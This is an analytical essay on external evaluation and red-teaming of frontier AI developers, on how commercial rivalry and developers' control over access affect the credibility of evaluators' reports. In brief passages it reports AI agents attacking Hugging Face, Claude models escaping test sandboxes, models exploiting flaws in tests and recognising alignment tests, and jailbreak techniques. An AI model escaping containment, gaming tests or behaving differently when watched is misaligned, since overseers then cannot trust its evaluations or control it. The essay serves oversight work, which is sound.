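# External evaluation and red-teaming across competing AI developers: the conditions for credibility

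## Who tests AI developers from outside, and why rivalry makes it hard

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of a developer's safety practices, by people the developer does not employ. "Developer" here means a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, and "evaluator" means the outside person or organisation that does the testing. Developers also test their own models, and when they release one they often publish a "system card", a document that mentions the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached those results. Readers therefore mostly have to take the developer's word for them.

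Only specialists complained about this until the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both developers have since promised to let outsiders examine them more closely.

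### What outsiders do

The most familiar kind of outside work is a model evaluation. The evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, either to measure what the model can do or to find out whether it lies, exceeds its instructions or otherwise misbehaves. When a model turns out to be very capable in biology or hacking, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures models' abilities in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, and it then got only four. AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Someone told only that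 outside specialists had tested Astra's abilities in biology would probably not realise how little time they had.

Even an evaluation done without time pressure supports only limited conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Mallen still thinks the work has produced real knowledge, including fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing so to pursue some distant goal.

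Red-teaming is testing that deliberately looks for failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls it adversarial testing in its report on third-party assessments. Red-teamers look for ways to break a safety measure, while other evaluators might only check that it exists. They write prompts that get around a model's safety training (jailbreaks), gradually wear down its refusals over long conversations, or refer to a chemical compound in an unusual notation. In 2025 OpenAI tried jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude 4 models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the models did worse on these than on tests of the "instruction hierarchy", which check whether a model follows higher-ranking instructions when lower-ranking ones contradict them.

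Red teams can also test systems other than models. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a red-team exercise against the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because, as the Forum acknowledges, even expert teams can miss a method that an attacker finds after release.

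A practice review examines the developer's own reasoning and conduct. The reviewer reads the developer's safety claims, the tests behind them and the rules for deciding on a release, and checks whether the conclusions follow. One example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report along with other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public version understated how much Anthropic's development was speeding up. Questioning a model could not have settled either point, because both concerned how the company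 had described its own position. However, reviews rely on documents, which record how safeguards should work, and the Forum concedes that documents give a limited view of how safeguards perform under stress.

An incident investigation works back from something that has gone wrong to its causes. Tom's Guide summarises METR's proposed method as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. An investigator has to ask the developer for evidence it already holds, whereas a model evaluator can produce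 evidence by questioning the model.

### Who the evaluators are

Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, estimated to NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that developers have turned to for support. METR concentrates on how far AI systems can act on their own and speed up AI research. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. Apollo Research tests for scheming, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an agreement under which Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether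 its models behave as intended.

Commercial firms also do this work. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting group Accenture, works with Anthropic. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings. The Forum calls outside work "supplementation" when it extends a developer's testing without checking the developer's claims. Such work can make a model safer while giving the public little reason to believe the developer.

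Governments run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an international network of these institutes, founded in 2024, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making evaluations comparable. A state institute may also have knowledge that developers lack, especially when a test involves classified subjects.

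Academics and other independent researchers may test models without a contract, but some fear that developers will ban their accounts or sue them for testing without permission. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google for a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith testers from both, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*. This is less of a problem for models that anyone can download. METR evaluated several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement.

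Developers have even tested one another. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the surrounding safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models, or better, but saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. A competitor has the skill to run these tests and no obvious motive to flatter, although two firms evaluating each other at the same time have some reason to soften their criticism. The tests put few secrets at risk because they covered only public models.

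### From invited testers to embedded evaluators

Outside testing began largely by invitation. OpenAI asked individual specialists to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and METR dates its first published evaluation, of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, to the same month. Evaluations around the time of a release then became regular, and METR expanded its work to include reviews of developers' methods and risk reports in October 2025 and the Hugging Face investigation in August 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

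### The problem of rivalry

Like any company under inspection, AI developers want to pass. Testing them from outside is harder because they also compete with one another on what the evaluators examine.

Most research on the strongest models happens inside the companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell how fast progress is going, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Evaluators need the developer's consent, and the developer chooses them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this arrangement worries experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research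 said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test before release. Such haste is unsurprising given the competition, since a rival may be selling a newer model while testing continues.

Dependence on the developer's consent can affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI ultimately gave them. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their motive was public-spirited, but it meant that developers' likely reactions influenced the text. Developers also have a lot to gain or lose from what evaluators publish. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to go public when METR's findings on Anthropic's research appeared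 in November 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI also worried that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, people familiar with the talks over embedding told Reuters. One proposal was for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators work. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR's embedded team because evaluators may also work for other companies. Limiting evaluators to one developer would protect secrets, but in a field of a few dozen organisations it would also tie up scarce evaluators and make it harder for them to compare developers.

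Developers have reasonable grounds for caution about sharing information with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some safety evidence would be useful to malicious actors, and that other material, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum holds that evaluators should receive only the minimum information necessary, and should show that they can protect it before they get it, which is ordinary security practice. But the minimum is hard to set, because judging a risk can require information that the developer regards as crucial intellectual property.

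METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how severe the overlap between what evaluators need and what competitors want can be. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

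McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that it might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The second argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if the danger lies in the speed of the race, publishing ways to go faster would add to it. But many of the same deletions would serve both safety and commercial advantage, and nobody outside can tell which motive explains a particular one. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

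Strict terms put a developer at a greater disadvantage when its competitors have not accepted them. It may have to delay a release until evaluators finish, and it exposes itself to unwelcome findings while its rivals publish none. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a "race to the bottom" under commercial incentives and argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes an opposite pressure, the "Race to the Top". A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits, who tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this mechanism works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On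 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example draws others into the race for more powerful AI as well as the race for better conduct, which is not worthwhile if even the best conduct on offer is inadequate.

OpenAI promised to match the embedding pledge within days of its announcement. This is weak evidence that developers copy one another's good practices, because the promise also followed the Hugging Face attack, and ITPro attributes OpenAI's eventual agreements with evaluators to political pressure. Amodei has also called on governments to require the other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment, rather than relying on example alone.

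## What makes an outside test credible

The leading developers and their critics now agree that outsiders should examine the most capable models, but they disagree about when anyone else should believe the outsiders' reports. Most readers will never meet the evaluator or see the developer's internal records. They have only a published document to judge by, and often its main finding is that the evaluator found nothing seriously wrong.

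### How far a clean report should move a reader

The developer wants a good result. Even honest people who have spent a year building a model and its safeguards will tend to look for evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI gives this as a reason for inviting outsiders, who provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

The same interest can affect the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many evaluators are small organisations that could come to depend on contracts from the companies they test, and that their staff may own shares in a developer or later take a job there. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing shows that such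 incentives bias findings towards what management wants, and that scrutiny can weaken even without fraud.

Readers cannot check the result for themselves. In most sciences, a doubter can try to repeat the experiment, but here the developer owns the model being tested. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) concedes that even invited evaluators may be unable to repeat a developer's tests in full, because that could expose trade secrets or require infrastructure the developer cannot safely share. Readers who have only the published report can check much less. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, although downloading a model does not reveal how its developer trained it.

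A clean report, meaning one without adverse findings, is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would have been less likely to receive one. If nearly every system gets a clean report whether or not it is safe, the report is almost worthless as evidence. Finding nothing is good evidence that there was nothing to find if the search would probably have turned up a fault and the searcher would have been free to report it. The Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments, which is too strict as a flat rule.

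Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on those two provisos. Suppose a reader initially thinks a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Let *d* be the chance that the evaluator finds the fault in an unsafe system, and *p* the chance that a fault, once found, gets into the published report. Assume that evaluators never raise a false alarm about a safe system. Now imagine 100 such systems, 20 of them unsafe. If *d* is 0.9, evaluators find the fault in 18 of the 20. If *p* is 1, all 18 faults become public, and the clean reports go to the 80 safe systems and the 2 unsafe ones the evaluators missed. A system with a clean report then has a 2 in 82 chance of being unsafe, or about 2%.

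| Chance of finding the fault (*d*) | Chance of publishing it (*p*) | Unsafe systems with a clean report | All systems with a clean report | Remaining chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 82 | about 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 91 | about 12% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 14 | 94 | about 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 17 | 97 | about 17.5% |

The formula for the last column is 0.2(1 − *dp*) / [0.2(1 − *dp*) + 0.8]. The inputs are illustrative and don't come from a real evaluation. A reader who starts out more suspicious also ends up more suspicious. For example, a reader who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the system is unsafe would still put it at 46% after the weakest process in the table.

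Whatever the starting point, *d* and *p* matter only through their product, so strength in one cannot make up for serious weakness in the other. An evaluator who is certain to find every fault still leaves the reader at 11% if half of the faults never become public. A developer that lets evaluators publish whatever they like, but gives them so little access that they find only three faults in ten, leaves the reader at 15%. Improving one also helps more when the other is high. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 1 removes about ten percentage points of doubt when *d* is 0.9, but only about two and a half when *d* is 0.3. A developer that has restricted access therefore gives up little by being generous about publication, and readers who know only the publication terms will be too impressed by them.

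The table also assumes that a suppressed fault leaves no trace, because the report is published without it. Suppose instead that the developer could only block whole reports, and that everyone knew a test was under way. With *d* at 0.9, a clean report would then leave about a 2% chance of a fault even if the developer blocked half of the adverse reports, and silence after a known test would be alarming. This is a good reason to announce evaluations in advance and mark redactions where they occur. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, go some way towards this. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to do so, Apollo can say that it declined.

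Adverse findings are easier to believe than clean reports because they come out against the developer's interest, but they can still be wrong. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. False alarms make a clean report slightly weaker evidence than in the table, because some safe systems fail to get one. They also give developers a legitimate reason to check a draft for errors before publication.

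### Why evaluators miss faults

Evaluators may miss faults because they have too much material and too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents during the short Hugging Face investigation. The investigators disclosed this and acknowledged that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Readers can therefore discount the findings, but they cannot tell how many faults a slower investigation would have found.

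A test can also be too weak to show what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mostly about this problem. Much of its advice concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may finish a long task in one harness but not in another. The number of tokens a model is allowed to use also affects its score. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest limit tested. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound. Anyone who treats it as the maximum will think the model is safer than it is.

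The right harness depends on the claim under test. To estimate how dangerous a model could be, the evaluator should use the strongest realistic setup. To compare two models, it should hold the conditions fixed, even if neither model then performs at its best. To test safeguards, it should work as a determined attacker would. When the Institute's specialists tested GPT-5.5 this way, they found one attack pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that applied it automatically. Testers who only typed prompts by hand might well have concluded that the safeguards were sound.

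Models themselves may hide faults. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, so it did not appear to be "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison cases. OpenAI reports both results and warns against reading too much into the apparent lack of sandbagging. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, then *d* is lower than it looks, and the evaluator's honesty does not raise it. Access to the model's reasoning helps, and OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo such access since GPT-5.

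### Longino's conditions for objective criticism

The arithmetic treats an evaluator as a detector with a known failure rate. In practice, evaluators and developers argue about what a result means, and readers need a way to judge whether the argument was fair. Philosophers of science have long studied a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* lists the reliability of peer review and the challenges of privately funded research among the field's concerns.

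In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the American philosopher of science Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, an influential view she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Every researcher relies on background assumptions, many of which they do not notice. Someone who does not share those assumptions is more likely to spot them, so a community is objective to the degree that it exposes its members' assumptions to criticism and lets the criticism change what they believe.

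Longino thinks this takes four conditions. There must be recognised venues for criticism, as journals and conferences are for scientists. There must also be uptake, which means that people whose work is criticised have to respond with new data, reasons or arguments, or change their view, rather than just tolerate the critic politely. The community needs shared public standards, so that a critic can appeal to something the other side already accepts. Finally, it needs tempered equality of intellectual authority. A view should not win because its holder has more money or power, but the equality is "tempered" because the community may allow for differences in knowledge and training. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* describes this as equal authority among the qualified.

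Much of this carries over to AI testing. An evaluator from biosecurity or computer security will question assumptions that a developer's staff have stopped noticing. The arithmetic leaves out uptake, because *d* and *p* cover only what happens up to publication, and readers also want to know what the developer did next. Developers do sometimes act on recommendations. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open model gpt-oss and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations. The condition of equality also explains the trouble with the Hugging Face report, where the developers' power over future invitations had affected the text without anyone having to use it.

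However, Longino was writing about peers. A scientist rejected by one journal can submit to another, and can often repeat a rival's experiment without asking the rival. An outside evaluator needs the developer's invitation, and the developer holds the evidence. Longino's list has no condition about access to evidence, perhaps because critics within a science can usually get it. In AI testing, access has to come first, because a venue for criticism is little use to evaluators who have nothing to examine.

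Equality of authority is the hardest condition to carry over, even if everyone acts in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a developer's own teams know their systems better than any visitor. But if authority depends on knowledge, most of it goes to the developer, which wants a good result. One way to address this is to divide authority by subject. The developer's engineers should have more say on how a monitoring system works, but they have no special authority on whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a release. A visitor who has examined several companies may judge that better.

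In *The Third Way*, Kitcher (2002) found Longino's positive account interesting and fruitful, but the form of pluralism she favours unclear and poorly motivated. Pluralism here is roughly the view that several different accounts of the same thing may each be legitimate. That view would be awkward in safety testing, where someone eventually has to decide whether to release a model. But the four conditions are a useful check on how an evaluation went, even for a reader who thinks only one answer can be right.

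Shared standards are also in some tension with diversity among critics. *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* (Freedman, 2009) examines Longino's claim that a diverse set of investigators is the way to make scientific knowledge objective. If critics must accept the community's standards before their criticism counts, those with the most unusual views may never get a hearing. AI testing is so new that whoever writes the standards first has a great deal of influence. When OpenAI launched its embedding programme in November, it told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In practice, the companies and the few organisations they invite will set them. Tech Policy Press raised a similar concern about OpenAI's $500,000 public red-teaming contest. It commended the company for seeking outside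 input, but asked who decides what counts as evidence when the organiser also sets the scope and the rules for presenting findings.

### Harmful dissent

Longino's conditions may also seem too lenient toward critics. Philosophers of science Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent holds knowledge back. They meant campaigns to manufacture doubt, such as the tobacco industry's funding of studies that questioned the link between smoking and cancer, and especially the attacks on climate science. Climate researchers had to answer the same objections repeatedly, and some became more timid about stating their conclusions.

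Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful: wrongly rejecting the disputed conclusion would do serious damage, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, the research protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are largely different people.

A developer could fairly worry that a rival might pay for a damaging test, or that campaigners who want to stop AI development might publish hundreds of trivial failures and demand a reply to each one. Even a sincere evaluator may get more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one. Engineers who have to answer weak criticism have less time to fix real faults.

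Longino's conditions also apply to critics. A critic who repeats an objection and ignores the answer fails the uptake condition, and a critic whose tests violate the shared standards gives the developer a good reason to reject those tests. A developer can meet the uptake condition by publicly explaining why it will not make changes, and one careful answer can address many repetitions of the same complaint.

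Biddle and Leuschner's conditions also fit most outside criticism of AI developers poorly, because they describe doubt that protects producers and harms the public. An evaluator who warns that a model is dangerous asks the producer to accept a burden, such as a delayed release, to protect the public. A developer that used shoddy arguments to cast doubt on a sound warning would come closer to the tobacco case.

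Developers have limited staff time, so they will need some way to decide which criticisms to answer in full. They can reasonably decide by the strength of the evidence. The critic's motive is a poor basis, especially when the company being criticized is the one guessing what that motive is.

### What evaluators and companies ask for

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. Some signatories work for organisations that stand to gain from better access to developers. But the terms would also restrict evaluators, since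 an embedded organisation could have no other significant commercial business with the companies.

The letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control, meaning the power to decide what their report says. Developers should not own or govern them, and no payment or reward may depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
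- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the developer's board without a filter and publish their evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects certain critical interests.
- Developers should not retaliate over unwelcome findings or reasonable choices of method. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after a critical report.
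- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The companies' lists start from different concerns. The Frontier Model Forum, which describes its members' practices and does not claim to set standards, names four principles: rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and the ability to keep information secure. OpenAI's playbook is about what makes a test technically sound. In September 2026, four days after the letter, OpenAI added a document with four areas for outside review and seven principles for conducting it. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, the principles include a clearly agreed scope, proportionate access, transparent methods, competent and independent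 evaluators, and responsible publication.

Evaluators and companies both say that evaluators should know their subject, explain their methods, exercise independent judgement and protect information that could do harm. But they don't always mean the same thing by these requirements.

On independence, the letter's signatories are concerned with ownership and money, while the Frontier Model Forum writes mainly about independent judgement and methods. For some open-ended tests, the Forum would even accept a developer's own employees if they are sufficiently separate from the teams whose work they check. Even if such employees used excellent methods, the developer would still pay their salaries, so a sceptical reader would have little more reason to believe them than to believe the developer itself.

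The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior staff, while the Frontier Model Forum wants them to receive the minimum information necessary. OpenAI's "proportionate" access is subject to legal, security and intellectual-property limits. How much access evaluators need depends on the developer's claim. Testing a claim that a model refuses certain requests requires little more than the model and its safeguards, but testing a claim that training did not encourage deception requires evidence about the training.

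According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's September document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and OpenAI expects each claim to name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Readers can then compare how much the claim covers with how much access the developer gave. If a developer makes a broad claim but gives narrow access, *d* will be low for much of what it has claimed.

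The lists also differ on publication. The Frontier Model Forum sets out no right to publish, and leaves rules for sharing findings to future work. Constantin reports that under OpenAI's September principles, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. It is sensible to give a developer time to fix a dangerous weakness before attackers hear of it, but the report should still describe the weakness afterwards. If the report omits it because the developer has fixed it, readers will never learn that the developer's own checks had missed it. The letter is stricter on redaction, but it allows for "critical interests in intellectual property", and Anthropic might well have defended its heavy redactions to METR's October assessment on that ground. Much would depend on who decides which interests are critical.

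Only the signatories offer much protection to an evaluator who fears the consequences of publishing. OpenAI's playbook contains nothing on funding, editorial control or retaliation, and Punto Informatico's list has no protection against retaliation either. An evaluator with the right to publish a damaging finding might still soften it for fear of losing the next contract, which lowers *p* without breaching the agreement.

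The signatories say little about how to design a good test. An organisation with complete independence and full access can still use a weak harness and miss what a better-equipped attacker would find. OpenAI's playbook is much more useful on this, although it advises running at least a baseline test of OpenAI's models in Codex, which is the company's own tool. OpenAI also says that the playbook is not meant to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). This is a large gap, because misalignment is one of the main things that embedded evaluators are supposed to look for.

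Both OpenAI and the signatories want more than one evaluator, but they mostly picture each organisation testing the area it knows best. This covers more ground, but two evaluators may rarely examine the same question, so they will have few disagreements to report. Overlap is also valuable because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, agreement between independent parties using different methods strengthens confidence. In the earlier example, when one evaluator with a 30% chance of finding the fault reported nothing, readers were left with a 15% probability that the fault existed, even if the evaluator had full freedom to publish. If a second evaluator of the same quality also found nothing, and its misses were unrelated to the first's, that probability would fall to about 11%. If both worked from the same restricted set of documents and missed the same things, it would stay at 15%.

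Uptake gets the least attention of Longino's four conditions. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to make recommendations developers can act on, the signatories want a direct line to the board, and OpenAI asks for time to make fixes. All of them seem to expect developers to respond to criticism, but the letter, the playbook and the Frontier Model Forum's report don't require a developer to answer a finding in public. A developer could meet all five of the letter's conditions, let an evaluator publish a serious fault, and never say whether it had fixed it.

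## Independence from the company under test

An evaluator is independent if it has no ties of money, ownership, career or dependence that would give it reason to favor the developer. An evaluator that favors the developer rarely lies, but it might choose the milder of two defensible wordings, leave out a test that would annoy the developer, or stop looking a day early, and readers of the report would not notice. Milder wording can hide a fault from the public, and a skipped test can mean that nobody finds it, so ties to the developer can lower both *p* and *d*.

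Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independence by what evaluators can do. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources for the test. They must also be able to run and repeat tests, and to keep doing so over time. By this definition, an organisation that may publish whatever it likes is not independent if someone else can cut off its computing power.

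### Ties between evaluators and developers

The most obvious tie is money, since an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it. A developer may also own shares in the evaluator or have a say in running it, and the evaluator's staff may own shares in the developer. Staff shareholdings are hard to avoid when evaluators recruit from AI companies because, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, former employees usually have to wait before they can sell.

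An evaluator may also do other business with the developer, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Accenture, for example, has evaluators embedded at Anthropic and a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. The other work may be worth far more than the evaluation, so the evaluator may have much more to lose than its evaluation fee.

Staff at evaluators and developers can have ties even where their organisations have none. Evaluators hire from developers and lose staff to them, and the two groups often know each other socially. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. METR also disclosed that some of the people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

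An evaluator that has cut every other tie to a developer may still hope to be invited back. METR has acknowledged that its work with non-public models and its free use of developers' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Even an unpaid volunteer with no shares in the developer and no interest in working there would need its consent to test its next unreleased model.

Independence is different from competence (the ability to find faults) and impartiality (weighing the evidence without favouring either side). A former OpenAI engineer who still owns shares may be fair, and a campaigner with no ties to any company may have reached a verdict before the test began. Readers use independence as a rough substitute for impartiality because they can find out who paid for the work but cannot inspect an evaluator's state of mind.

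Official and industry documents also distinguish independence from competence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers evaluators' qualifications as well as their independence, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists independent methods and extra expertise as separate benefits of outside assessment.

In a young field, independence and competence often conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR says its new conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias".

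Accepting an evaluator's ties to the developer in exchange for expertise can be reasonable. Suppose an expert with ties finds 90% of faults but reports only 70% of those, while a newcomer with no ties finds half the faults and reports them all. If readers initially see a 20% chance that the system is faulty, a clean report from the expert lowers it to about 8%, and one from the newcomer lowers it to about 11%. If the expert were much more timid about reporting faults, the newcomer's clean report would lower it more. But outsiders don't know how timid the expert is, and the expert may not know either.

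### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on these ties comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

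In a two-year trial with the regulator, the economists randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. Plants under the new arrangement were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing one, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their reports were.

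Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

By these figures, a clean audit was weak evidence that a plant complied. Out of 100 plants, 59 broke the limit and auditors reported 7. If those 7 really had broken it, the other 52 offenders were among the 93 plants with clean reports. A plant with a clean report therefore had a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for all plants. In the earlier arithmetic, *dp* was about 0.12.

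Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the heaviest polluters.

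The old system in Gujarat resembles AI evaluation in that the company under test chooses its examiner. The experiment shows that this arrangement can corrupt reports on a large scale, even when the law requires the audit and a regulator reads the result. It also suggests that changing the arrangement can improve reports without finding better auditors. However, the new arrangement changed several things at once, so its overall effect doesn't show how much a central pool alone would help.

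Random assignment would be difficult in AI. Gujarat's auditors all did much the same job, but an organisation that measures models' knowledge of biology cannot replace one that studies whether models deceive their developers. A central body could still choose at random among the qualified organisations in each subject, although some subjects may have only one or two.

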